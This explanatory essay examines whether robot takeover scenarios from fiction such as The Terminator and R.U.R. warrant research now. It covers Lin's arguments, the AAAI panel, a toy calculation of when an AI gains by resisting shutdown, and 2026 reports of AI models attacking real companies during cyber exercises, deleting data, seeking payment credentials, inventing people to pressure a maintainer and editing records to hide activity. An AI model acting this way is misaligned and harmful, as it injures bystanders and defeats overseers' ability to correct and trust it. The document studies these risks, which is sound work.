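# Robot takeover scenarios from fiction: do they deserve research effort now?

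## The scenario and the case for setting it aside

In a robot takeover story, machines turn on their human makers and take power by force. The plot is as old as the word "robot", which Karel Čapek introduced in his play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which manufactured workers rise up and kill almost all of humankind. James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984) is the best-known modern version, and "Terminator scenario" has become shorthand for any such story. Ethicists and computer scientists disagree about whether these stories point to a danger that deserves research now or one that can wait.

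The philosopher Patrick Lin, who directs the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group at California Polytechnic State University, argued for waiting in *Ethical Robotics and Why We Really Fear Bad Robots*, an interview with The Next Web dated 30 December 2010. Asked whether robot ethics was mainly speculative, Lin replied that speculation is not an objection by itself. Counterterrorism planners imagine attacks that have not happened and may never happen, and he thought such planning often useful, "no matter how remote the odds are". But he wanted to limit speculation to what science makes possible and likely. He thought robot takeover scenarios fell outside that limit because they were "so distant, if even possible, that it's hard to justify investing much effort" on them at present.

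Lin said the most urgent issues concerned military robots. Armed forces drive much technological research, and they relax rules that would bind a civilian engineer. Engineers should test a robot for use in a city to make sure it kills nobody, but a robot used in war may be meant to kill. Lin therefore expected the hard ethical questions to arise first on the battlefield, and he thought it reasonable to worry that a military would, as soon as it could, field a machine that makes life-and-death decisions by itself. His other examples, including robot babysitters and liability for robotic surgery, were also near-term issues.

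Earlier in the interview he had dismissed the Terminator scenario more sharply, as not plausible or near-term enough "to be seriously discussed now". His later remark is easier to defend and fairer to test, because it rules out only "much effort", and only "at present", rather than all serious discussion.

### Terms

*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008) defines a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. Under this definition, a Predator drone is a robot to the extent that it makes some decisions itself, such as how to navigate, while a remote-controlled toy car is not. An AI system is software that perceives, learns, reasons or decides. It may run inside a robot or on servers, without a body.

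Takeover means that AI systems, with or without robot bodies, gain lasting power over humanity against its will. Loss of control is broader and means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, whether or not it has a plan. Ordinary automation can cause a milder form of this without a takeover. According to Lin and his co-authors, a fallen tree set off a cascade of computer-initiated shutdowns in the North American blackout of 2003, leaving people practically no time to intervene.

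Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its makers and users did not intend. *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017) quotes Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, on a common cause: people are bad at specifying objectives and constraints, so the solutions AI agents find "are often not what we had in mind". Most misalignment is only a nuisance. A takeover could also happen without misalignment, if someone built a system to seize power and it worked as intended.

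"Research effort" covers money, researchers' time and policymakers' attention, which are scarce in different ways. A donor who cares only about takeover may bring money that nobody would have spent on surgical robots, but a legislator who spends an hour on takeover can't spend it on another subject.

### The argument in premises

Lin was answering questions, and he did not lay out a formal argument. Reconstructed, it runs like this:

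1. Takeover is distant.
2. It may be impossible.
3. The effort available for studying the risks of machines is limited.
4. Nearer problems are more pressing.
5. So takeover deserves little effort at present.

Lin's 2010 argument assumes, without saying so, that research effort is limited. Otherwise there would be no need to choose. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, written after a March 2023 open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments, uses the same argument but states the limit explicitly. It accepts that extreme risks are possible but argues that researchers with limited resources should deal with more urgent harms first.

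Forecasts, their track record and measured growth in what AI systems can do all bear on the claim that a takeover is far off. Which technology matters for the timing depends on how a takeover would happen. If it requires an army of walking machines, the date depends on progress in robotics. If AI systems could do it through computer networks and human helpers, the date could move closer even without progress in robotics.

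"If even possible" contains two separate doubts. The philosopher John Hawthorne and his co-authors analyse the case for existential risk (a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) as a pair of claims: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The case for takeover divides the same way, although takeover requires less than destruction. Rising scores on hard tasks are evidence about power but not about what powerful systems would do, since a system could be immensely capable and entirely obedient. Evidence about behaviour includes whether systems deceive their overseers or resist shutdown in tests, and whether engineers can reliably prevent it.

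Budgets and headcounts would show how limited the effort is, and whether work on takeover draws on the same money and staff as work on military robots. The priority of nearer problems depends partly on the harm that robots already do and partly on how likely the distant threat is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) says that doubts about speculative future threats may make it relatively more attractive to work on other causes, including poverty, climate change and the immediate harms of AI. Conversely, evidence that takeover is likelier than Lin supposed would weaken his ranking, even if military robots stayed as dangerous as before.

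Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also requires that the work can wait. Research takes time to produce usable results, and a danger thirty years off is no reason for delay if the remedy takes forty. Lin defended waiting with a line he attributed to Churchill, about grasping the chain of destiny one link at a time. Yet his own examples in that interview are evidence against waiting. The Human Genome Project began in 1990, and by his count Americans waited 17 years for legislation against genetic discrimination by employers and insurers. Companies sold sunblock containing nanoparticles when there were few studies of whether the body absorbs them. Lin called this lag a "policy vacuum", a phrase he borrowed from James Moor of Dartmouth. If ethics and policy usually trail technology by many years, the distance of a danger is a weaker reason for inaction than he suggested.

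The premises also leave out how bad a takeover would be. Lin did not deny that it would be terrible, but he treated it as too remote for that to matter much. His conclusion also depended on when he was writing, so it could have been right in 2010 and be wrong now.

### The 2008 report for the US Navy

Two years before the interview, Lin had written about the subject at greater length with the roboticist George Bekey and the philosopher Keith Abney. The US Office of Naval Research sponsored their report, which lists "robots running amok" among its technical challenges. Lin and colleagues write that robots might break free of human programming through their own learning, by building other robots without the constraints, through malfunction or programming error, or because somebody hacks them. Such machines would be very hard to defeat, since armies want durable robots that can attack. Earlier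 weapons at least needed a human operator, whom the authors call the "soft underbelly" of the system, but an autonomous robot doesn't have that weak point. A kill switch would put one back, but an enemy might learn to use it.

They then sort these routes by how soon each could happen. Robots that fully manufacture other robots, or that radically evolve their intelligence and escape any programmed morality, would not appear "for quite some time", but they treat hacking as a near-term possibility. The split is sensible, and it means that Lin and his co-authors already counted some loss of control among the problems worth working on. They postponed work on loss of control that the machines themselves cause.

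They don't say how long "quite some time" is, and they give no probability. This is a little surprising, because elsewhere they insist on separating how serious a harm would be from how probable it is. Their example is a ten-kilometre asteroid, which could end the human species but is unlikely to hit Earth. Astronomers can count craters and track orbits to judge that risk, but there was no comparable evidence for the judgement about machines.

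Lin and his co-authors also answer people who conclude from "Terminator" fears that society should follow a precautionary principle, slowing or halting work on a technology until it has dealt with the possible catastrophes. They accept that this may be right for some technologies. In robotics, they reply, many of the issues did not seem imminent enough to justify a moratorium, "just more investigation", which could go on in parallel with development. They add that precaution conflicts with military planners' search for better tools. That is a reason to expect resistance to a moratorium, but it has no bearing on whether one is warranted. Their case against a moratorium still leaves room for research, and they call for some.

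Their confidence about the far future rests partly on an assumption about how engineers would build robots. The report introduces it to address a different problem, raised by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had argued that deploying autonomous military robots is immoral because nobody could be held responsible for their war crimes. Lin and his co-authors respond that such a robot would have what the literature calls a "slave morality", meaning that it would have no goals of its own and would pursue only those of whoever commands it. They picture a program with one part that revises itself as the robot learns better ways to reach its goals. A second part, which the robot cannot overwrite, holds the goals themselves, in this case the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A properly programmed robot could therefore disobey only by mistake, and the commanding officer would remain to blame.

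They do consider what would happen if the barrier failed. They use "rampancy" to mean an AI overwriting its own programming, or at least its most fundamental goals, and they want designers to avoid it "at all costs". Their solution is to refuse to build a machine that could choose its own ends, though nobody knew how to build one at the time.

This was a reasonable design for a robot running hand-written software, but it fits today's AI systems poorly. Training adjusts a large neural network as a whole. Developers do not write its goals into a separate, protected part, and they infer from its behaviour what goals it has learned. Such a system could be misaligned from its first day of use without having overwritten anything.

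Lin and his co-authors came close to seeing this. In their introduction, they say it is sorely outdated to believe that robots do only what their programmers tell them to do. Large teams write programs of millions of lines that no single member knows in full, and the parts interact in ways nobody has tested. Designers also cannot predict what a robot will learn, since if they could, they would program it in. Lin and his co-authors apply this reasoning to a robot's behaviour, but when they discuss its goals, they assume that correct programming will hold.

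Their main safeguard is long, realistic testing before deployment, though they acknowledge its limits. One limit, which they call the first-generation problem, is that some errors come to light only after the first machines have made them, and engineers then correct them in the next generation. This process is grim but workable for a faulty sentry gun, whereas after a takeover there might be no chance to correct the error.

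### The AAAI panel

Lin's view was close to the mainstream of computer science. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, convened a panel on long-term AI futures. Its brief included responding to concerns about losing human control of computer-based intelligences. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun, with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University as co-chairs. Nineteen of them met at Asilomar, California, on 21 and 22 February 2009.

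The interim report *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) describes overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, about a coming "singularity", and about the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group that studied these questions wanted scientists to tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and to turn attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

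The panel's members knew the technology well, and their agreement deserves weight. But the interim report gives no probabilities or dates, and very little of the reasoning behind their scepticism. One of its few supporting observations is about the pace of research, and this was the part of the panel's case most vulnerable to later events. Molecular biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 because their science was moving alarmingly fast, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

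The sceptics still asked for research. Panelists shared a sense that work on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex computational systems would be valuable for minimising unexpected outcomes. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical study of how likely its variants were. The panel also recommended investment in security against malware that learns and reasons, although the co-chairs knew of no such malware. The panel applied Lin's counterterrorism reasoning both to this malware, which it found easy to imagine, and to takeover, which it considered less likely.

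Popular writing was less guarded in dismissing the scenario. Brookings' *Gaming the robot revolution* lists conditions an uprising would have to meet and doubts each one. It argues that militaries value robots because they are expendable, so giving them a survival instinct would defeat the purpose. It also calls machine intelligence beyond the human level "by no means certain" and notes that the writer's Roomba vacuum cleaner still could not find its way out from under the sofa.

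### Later statements by the panel and by Lin

Several of the panel's leading members have since changed their position. In 2017 Selman told Conn that AI scientists differed over the size of the risk, but that he was "quite certain it's not zero". He still assumed such systems were far off, but because the consequences would be so large, he now thought part of the research community, though not all of it, should take the matter seriously.

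In May 2023 more than 350 researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* include Horvitz, Selman and David McAllester. McAllester had chaired the panel's group on pace and control. Three of the panel's 25 members do not make a new consensus, and a signature is not an argument, but these three had more to do with the panel's verdict on control than most. By contrast, *Existential risk I don't get it*, a letter in Andrew Ng's newsletter, likens the fear of extinction to earlier panics over elevators and cars, while granting that prominent scientists support this one.

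Lin has shifted less. In 2017 he signed the Asilomar AI Principles, one of which calls for planning against catastrophic and existential risks from AI in proportion to their expected impact. He told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that he agreed with that principle "in general". This went further than his 2010 position without retracting it. In *We're building superhuman robots. Will they be heroes, or villains?*, a Washington Post essay, he tells readers not to worry about a super-smart but somehow evil computer, because there are more urgent ethical issues now. His research has also stayed with such issues, and CETEP's profile, *Patrick Lin*, lists projects on AI and robot ethics, cybersecurity in outer space and risk assessment for military AI.

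Lin's objection had changed by 2017. In 2010 he had stressed that takeover was far away, an objection that weakens as the years pass. In 2017 he worried about multiplying very small probabilities by very large harms. He said the large numbers "might break the math", so that a remote catastrophe outweighs everything it is compared with. His example, for AI "or an asteroid or something", was a probability of 0.000001 percent, or one in a hundred million. He gave no estimate of his own for takeover.

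## Restate the film's plot as claims that can be tested

"The Terminator scenario" is too vague to be true or false. The films mix predictions about technology and human decisions with assumptions about a machine's goals, and some of these matter only to the drama. Splitting the plot into separate claims shows which of its steps a real takeover would also require.

### How Skynet takes power

A few lines of dialogue in the first two films explain the machines' rise. In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future describes a new network of defence computers, "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all". In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), a reprogrammed Terminator gives the steps. Cyberdyne Systems becomes the largest supplier of military computers, and its machines fly stealth bombers perfectly without crews. Congress then funds Skynet, which takes over strategic defence from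 human decision-makers on 4 August 1997. Skynet learns fast and becomes self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it responds by launching missiles at Russia, correctly expecting Russia to strike back at the United States. After the war it uses captured survivors as slave labour and builds machines to hunt down the rest.

In Robohub's *Beyond Asimov* (2016), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers finds little in this plot that is irrational. Deploying Skynet made sense given the perfect record. As a critical defence system it was "undoubtedly programmed to defend itself", and it found a solution that common sense or morality would have ruled out. For Kuipers, the critical mistake was handing over the nuclear arsenal. An earlier mistake was reading too much into the record. Years of faultless flying are good evidence of how the technology flies, but very little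 evidence of what it will do when it controls missiles and its operators are trying to turn it off, because nobody had ever put it in that position.

### Other stories, other causes

In the 1923 English version of Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the characters disagree about what caused the robots' revolt. Dr Gall, the factory's head of physiology, confesses that he secretly altered some robots, chiefly by making them more irritable. Helena, the general manager's wife, had asked him to do it, hoping that robots would hate less if they were more human. Gall thinks his changes caused the revolt, because the robots now know they are superior and hate people. Busman, who keeps the accounts, replies that Gall changed only a few hundred, about one robot in a million. He blames the number of robots and the demand that kept the factory producing them. Gall also blames Europe for training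 them as soldiers.

Gall may still be to blame despite Busman's arithmetic, since a few hundred ringleaders may be enough if the other robots follow orders. But Čapek also shows people passing up chances to prevent the revolt. Universities petition for limits on production, while shareholders, governments and manufacturers want more robots. The factory has a strict rule that any robot that suffers an "attack" goes to the stamping mill, but Helena gets an exception for Radius, a robot who has just told her he wants to be master over people. Radius later leads the assault.

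In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the trouble comes from the job people gave the machine. The United States puts a computer in charge of its nuclear weapons and seals it inside a mountain with its own reactor to protect it from enemies, which also keeps its makers out. Colossus asks for a link to its Soviet counterpart, and when the two governments cut the link, both computers fire missiles until the governments restore it. Colossus then declares that it will end war, as its designers intended, by ruling the world. Engineers try to overload it and to secretly disarm its missiles, but both plans fail. Colossus kills thousands of people but wants the rest alive and obedient.

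Isaac Asimov had grown tired of plots in which robots destroy their creators, and from 1942 he gave his robots Three Laws. Under the first, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. But in his story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), this law leads to a takeover. The Machines that manage the world economy extend it from individuals to humanity and conclude that humanity needs them in charge. They deliberately make errors that damage a few of their opponents and hide the reason so that nobody resists. One character is horrified, and another thinks it may be for the best.

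The machines' motives range from resentment in *R.U.R.* to benevolence in Asimov. But in each plot, people give machines soldiers' work or control of missiles or the economy because the machines do the job better or more cheaply, and then find that they can't take it back.

### What a takeover would need

The testable claims can leave out time travel. It lets the heroes fight the war before it starts, and in *Terminator 2* it helps create Skynet, because Cyberdyne's engineers work from the remains of the first Terminator, but real developers don't need technology from the future.

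The plot doesn't require Skynet to be conscious, even though the war starts soon after it "becomes self-aware". Skynet only needs to represent itself as something people can switch off, and predict what would happen if they did. A chess program protects its queen without, as far as anyone knows, feeling anything. Whether a machine has experiences may matter a great deal to how people should treat it, but it doesn't affect whether the machine launches missiles.

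Humanoid bodies are also not necessary for a takeover. Skynet kills most of humanity with nuclear missiles and only afterwards builds human-looking Terminators to infiltrate the survivors' hiding places. But a takeover means lasting power, and data centres and power stations need constant repair, so an AI system would need either capable robots or people who worked for it, willingly or under threat. Skynet uses both, while Colossus uses only people.

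Hatred is the last item to remove, which leaves four conditions. The system must have aims that conflict with people's, since otherwise it has no reason to act against them. It must be capable enough to beat human opposition, which doesn't require being cleverer than everybody at everything. It must have means of power, such as weapons, money, computer networks or the obedience of officials, whether people hand these over or the system takes them. And people must fail to correct it, either because they notice too late or because they try to stop it and can't.

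### Why resisting shutdown needs no malice

Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* argues that the aims would never conflict. People confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two evolved together in primates. Intelligence is only an ability to pursue goals, and it doesn't produce a wish to rule. The drive to dominate seems to be linked more closely to testosterone than to intelligence. Male elephants fight for rank, for example, while females live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct, and their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

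Most of this is plausible, and it rules out a machine that wants power for its own sake. But a system can also seek survival or power as an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps it achieve almost any other aim. The simplest example is staying switched on, because a system can't continue its task once it is off.

Suppose an AI system plans parcel deliveries and scores its plans by the number of parcels that arrive. Call its expected score V if it keeps running and v if people switch it off. Let q be the chance that resistance works, and c the number of parcels it expects to lose if it tries and fails. Complying gives v. Resisting gives qV + (1 − q)(v − c). Resistance therefore scores higher whenever

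q(V − v) > (1 − q)c.

In this example, the system delivers 1,000 parcels if it runs until Friday and 400 if it is switched off on Tuesday. If resisting has a 10% chance of success and failure carries a penalty of 50 parcels, the left side of the inequality is 60 and the right side is 45, so the system resists. If the penalty is 100 parcels, the right side rises to 90 and the system complies. No term in the inequality represents anger or fear, and delivering parcels is an ordinary goal.

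HAL, the spaceship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), turns on a crew who have discussed disconnecting him, because he thinks disconnection would endanger the mission. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known example, as retold in *Domination*, an essay on Matthew Butterick's website, an AI system told to make paperclips inadvertently consumes all the material on the planet. There is no fight, and the system needs no "evil sentience" to do this. The human error is describing the task incompletely, which is easier than building a machine with a will of its own. The essay concludes that such a misalignment is much more likely to cause catastrophe than malignant machines are. That ranking is reasonable, but the essay gives no probability for either.

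The argument from instrumental goals applies only to a system that plans ahead, knows people may switch it off, and has a task whose success depends on what happens afterwards. If the task ends before the shutdown, or if designers get the system to count a shutdown as no loss, V equals v and the system has nothing to gain by resisting. Scientific American is right that nothing forces designers to build systems that would gain by resisting, but this is reassuring only if designers can reliably set the goals they intend.

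Taking over the world also requires much more than avoiding a shutdown. The same reasoning extends to gaining money, computing power and influence, since more of these would help with nearly any task, but each step brings a greater risk of failure and gives more people a reason to object. The films skip these steps by giving Skynet a nuclear arsenal before it has any conflict with its operators. For a system without such means, q would be tiny for anything as large as a takeover, and the same calculation would favour obedience, at least until its position improved. Tests are needed to establish how AI systems actually behave when they face shutdown.

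### The dispute over the comparison

Many people who worry about AI catastrophe dislike hearing it compared to *The Terminator*. An AI risk summary in *The Conversation* says that the risks "in no way resemble the popular image of the Terminator", because Arnold Schwarzenegger's character has strength and armour but lacks extreme intelligence, the one trait that matters. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that films in which robots develop "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on the subject. In a 2018 conversation with Sam Harris, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. Harris called spontaneous malevolence a "cartoon fear" that nobody serious held.

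In *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, the pseudonymous blogger skluug (2022) collects several of these remarks and answers them. skluug points out that Skynet doesn't hate anyone. In the first film it sees all people as a threat, and in the second it fights back when they try to shut it down. Both motives are instrumental and close to what the researchers describe. For skluug, the stories and the real concern rest on the same two claims, that AI may become more powerful than people and that it may not share their goals. Matthew Yglesias, who interviewed Piper in 2021, agrees in *The case for Terminator analogies*, though he grants that most viewers remember a time-travelling android who gets into fights.

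The film's dialogue shows that skluug is right about Skynet's motive. Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different characters. The summary in The Conversation is about the robot that gives the film its title, which is a poor guide to the risk. Defenders of the comparison mean Skynet, which is hardly on screen. Someone who hears "like *The Terminator*" can't tell which one the speaker means.

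Some differences remain even with Skynet. The films show a roughly fair fight between people and machines, and Skynet never does anything especially clever. skluug suggests there would be no film if people stood no chance, and concludes that a real takeover by a superior intelligence would be "worse than Terminator". Skynet also acts alone and all at once, whereas the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has described slower failures in which people come to rely on many AI systems that seek influence. The Vox journalist Dylan Matthews took "influence" to mean persuasion and told readers that the disaster would not look like *The Terminator*. Christiano replied that he had meant influence over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example, and that this part of his account "really is more like Terminator".

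skluug also guesses at why people reject the comparison: they think the film makes the worry sound silly, so they deny a likeness that exists. He calls this dishonest as well as short-sighted, because what sounds silly to most listeners is the idea of machines exterminating humanity, and that idea is still there after the speaker has disowned the film. He offers no evidence about anyone's motives. The tactical point doesn't depend on them, but neither does it bear on how likely a takeover is.

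### Stories are not evidence

Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, wanted films kept out of the discussion because people reason from them as they would from historical cases. Some people who hear about a very smart AI ask, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" They don't believe the film, and none of its viewers hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of its fictional war. But they reason as if the war had happened on another planet much like Earth. Yudkowsky caught himself making the same mistake when he forgot that a character in a Vernor Vinge novel was fictional and indignantly defended the man's abilities on the ground that he had lost most of his hardware.

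A story makes a bad forecast partly because writers choose what is exciting. Yudkowsky cites Bostrom's example that hardly anyone makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct with no warning and no successor, although that may be much likelier than heroes defeating an army of robots. Correcting for this bias wouldn't be enough, because a novelist, unlike a forecaster, can't say "I don't know" and has to pick one line of events and fill it with detail. Yudkowsky parodies a story that leaves such details uncertain, with a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black disc from Stonehenge with 45%.

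His other objection is to starting an inquiry with a film's plot. He treats the plot of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, as a 100-bit proposition. Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities still open, so it would take about 98 bits to narrow 2 to the power of 100 possible futures to four that include this one. Anyone who begins by asking whether *The Matrix* will come true has skipped the search for that evidence. The question also introduces a contest between Us and Them, and draws attention away from duller questions about how people design AI systems in the first place.

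The four plots in which people hand over the means of power don't count as four pieces of evidence, because writers borrow from one another and a machine needs some access to be an interesting villain. A film can suggest a possibility worth checking, but the support for it has to come from elsewhere.

### The conjunction rule

Yudkowsky calls the particulars of a story "burdensome details", grouped under one short label so that they look like a single claim. By the conjunction rule, the probability that two things are both true can't exceed the probability of either one alone. Each added detail therefore leaves a prediction equally likely or less likely, even if it makes the scene feel more real.

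The plot of a film about a future defence computer might contain five claims: the computer's aims conflict with people's, it has the ability and access to seize power, people fail to correct it, it is conscious, and it commands humanoid robots. If each claim has a 50% chance of being true, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the truth of one doesn't affect the chances of the others, the chance that all five are true is about 3%. But a takeover doesn't need consciousness or humanoid robots, and the chance that the other three claims are true is 12.5%, four times as high. Showing that the whole plot is improbable therefore doesn't show that a takeover is equally improbable.

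A sceptic could also easily abuse this method to push any forecast towards zero, by splitting it into more and more steps and giving each one 50%. For example, counting ability and access as separate conditions at 50% each lowers the estimate from 12.5% to 6.25%, though nothing in the world has changed. The mistake is reusing the 50%. If ability and access together deserve 50%, each alone must deserve more, about 71% if they are equally likely and independent.

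It is also doubtful that the conditions are independent. If they aren't, the correct calculation multiplies the chance of the first condition by the chance of the second given the first, then by the chance of the third given both. Capability probably makes several of the other conditions more likely. People gave Skynet the missiles because it was so good at its job, and a more capable system would also be better at getting access nobody gave it and at avoiding correction. If the chance that correction fails rises from 50% to 80% once a system is both capable and at odds with people, the result in the example rises from 12.5% to 20%.

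Dependence can also lower the figure. Developers who see early signs of conflicting aims may test harder or withhold access, and systems that learn better may also be better at learning what people want. If correction then fails only 20% of the time, the result is 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show that how well people respond can change the answer by a factor of four, even if the first two conditions stay the same.

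### Rejecting a claim because a film made it

The opposite error is to treat a claim as false because it appears in science fiction. MIT Technology Review's *AI's PR Problem* (2017) suggests that people would probably worry less about artificial intelligence if it had a less "spooky" name. That may well be true, but the danger would be the same under any name. Likewise, the uneventful passing of 29 August 1997 refuted only the film's date.

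The danger from asteroids was real before Hollywood made films about it. In an interview that skluug quotes, Toby Ord recalls that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out as astronomers were winning political support for their work on asteroids. Both films are full of nonsense, and neither changed the chance of an impact. Likewise, neither the story of *The Terminator* nor its silliness is evidence about whether a robot takeover will happen.

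### The conditions to test

With the drama removed, the plot leaves four claims that evidence could support or undermine.

1. AI systems come to have aims that conflict with people's, strongly enough that they gain by resisting correction.
2. They become capable enough to prevail against human opposition, through long plans carried out in the real world as well as good answers to set questions.
3. They get access to means of power, as a gift or by breaking in, and to enough robots or human helpers to keep that power.
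4. Human correction fails: people do not notice in time, or they try to stop the systems and cannot.

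## Check each claim against what AI systems and robots can do

In 2010 nobody could test these conditions properly, because no machine came close to meeting any of them. By December 2026 there was evidence on all four, much of it from cybersecurity exercises that went wrong. Such evidence is useful for learning how these systems behave, but it is hard to generalise from.

### Conflicting aims

Today's AI systems have no counterpart to the protected store of goals that Lin and his co-authors described in 2008. Developers learn how a trained model tends to behave mainly by testing it, and in 2026 some of those tests reached real companies and people.

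Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, analysed four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In each, testers asked a model to retrieve secret data, the "flag", from a target machine. They told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards of the public versions.

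In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into strangers' accounts and stopped once it concluded that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

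In July, Anthropic said that in the first three incidents the models apparently took the internet for part of the exercise, which would make these cases of confusion more than misalignment. By September, the company thought it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers edited the evidence shown to Mythos 5 and restarted it from chosen points in the record. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed fresh copies of the model single pieces of the original evidence without the history, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

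Anthropic calls the fault biased reasoning, because the model tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic also found recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when that could cause harm. Opus 4.7 showed this more clearly, because it recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway. It assumed the target was part of the exercise and almost never questioned this. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

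Nobody wrote either fault into the models. Anthropic owned the models and had every record of their training, but it found no single cause in the training data and couldn't say where the behaviour came from. This is a serious problem for the 2008 picture, in which disobedience came from mistakes that a programmer could look for in the program.

In all four cases, though, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between models and no attempt to conceal what they had done. A model that breaks into a company to finish an exercise is using methods the company would object to, which is very different from trying to take control of the company or the world.

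The argument from instrumental goals doesn't require an AI system to have a grand ambition. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard list of instrumental goals, which includes self-preservation, gaining resources, improving one's own abilities and keeping one's final goals unchanged. Mythos 5 did try to gain resources. When it needed to pay for something partway through its exercise, it tried credentials for payment services and searched for cryptocurrency. It failed, and it never sought more than the exercise needed. Still, it sought resources even though its assigned task had nothing to do with money.

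None of the models showed self-preservation, but nobody tried to switch one off before it finished its task, so the incidents don't show whether any would have resisted. In separate tests by Palisade Research in 2025, some models interfered with a shutdown that would have cut their work short. Researchers at Google DeepMind attributed this to ambiguous instructions, and found that the resistance disappeared once they told the models plainly that the shutdown took priority.

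### The finding of no concealment

The finding about concealment holds for Anthropic's four cases but not for the model in general. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, had an incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone, but it invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the material it had left behind.

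AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and the other was a run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The nine runs are not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent and some later runs built on it, so they don't establish a 21% rate of misbehaviour.

The set-up also helped to produce the behaviour. AISI had told the agents to carry out an attack, deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that block cyberattacks. An error in some of the prompts also led agents to think that no solution existed within the rules. But some agents behaved the same way with instructions that would have let them solve the exercise as intended, so the set-up doesn't explain every run. AISI says it is still uncertain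 when the agent understood that it was acting on real people. This matters for judging how bad the model's dispositions are, but it matters less to the people affected.

Developers can reduce such behaviour without fully understanding it. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that adding more training exercises about alignment reduced biased reasoning. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the test doesn't show what they would do if they mistook a real setting for a simulation.

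Evidence on OpenAI's models is harder to interpret. OpenAI reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model respects security boundaries and stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. But AISI reported on 28 September 2026 that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI used a broad suite of tests and AISI looked at one kind of attack. A model could improve on average and still get worse in high-stakes situations. If so, an average is a poor guide to the first condition, because a takeover would depend on a capable system's worst behaviour rather than its typical behaviour.

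This evidence establishes the weak form of the condition. Learned systems sometimes pursue a task against the interests of people outside it, and occasionally deceive those people to do so. There is no comparable evidence that these systems have lasting aims that would give them a reason to resist correction after the task ends.

### The ability to beat opposition

Hacking is among the best-measured abilities an AI might use in a takeover. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It did not complete a simulation aimed at industrial control systems, but AISI noted that it got stuck in the ordinary computer network on the way, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that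 a newer version of Mythos later cleared every attack simulation AISI had at the time.

AISI had meanwhile built harder networks in consultation with the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company network. Experts had reviewed its security design, and AISI did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, without human help, and found attack paths that the designers had not intended.

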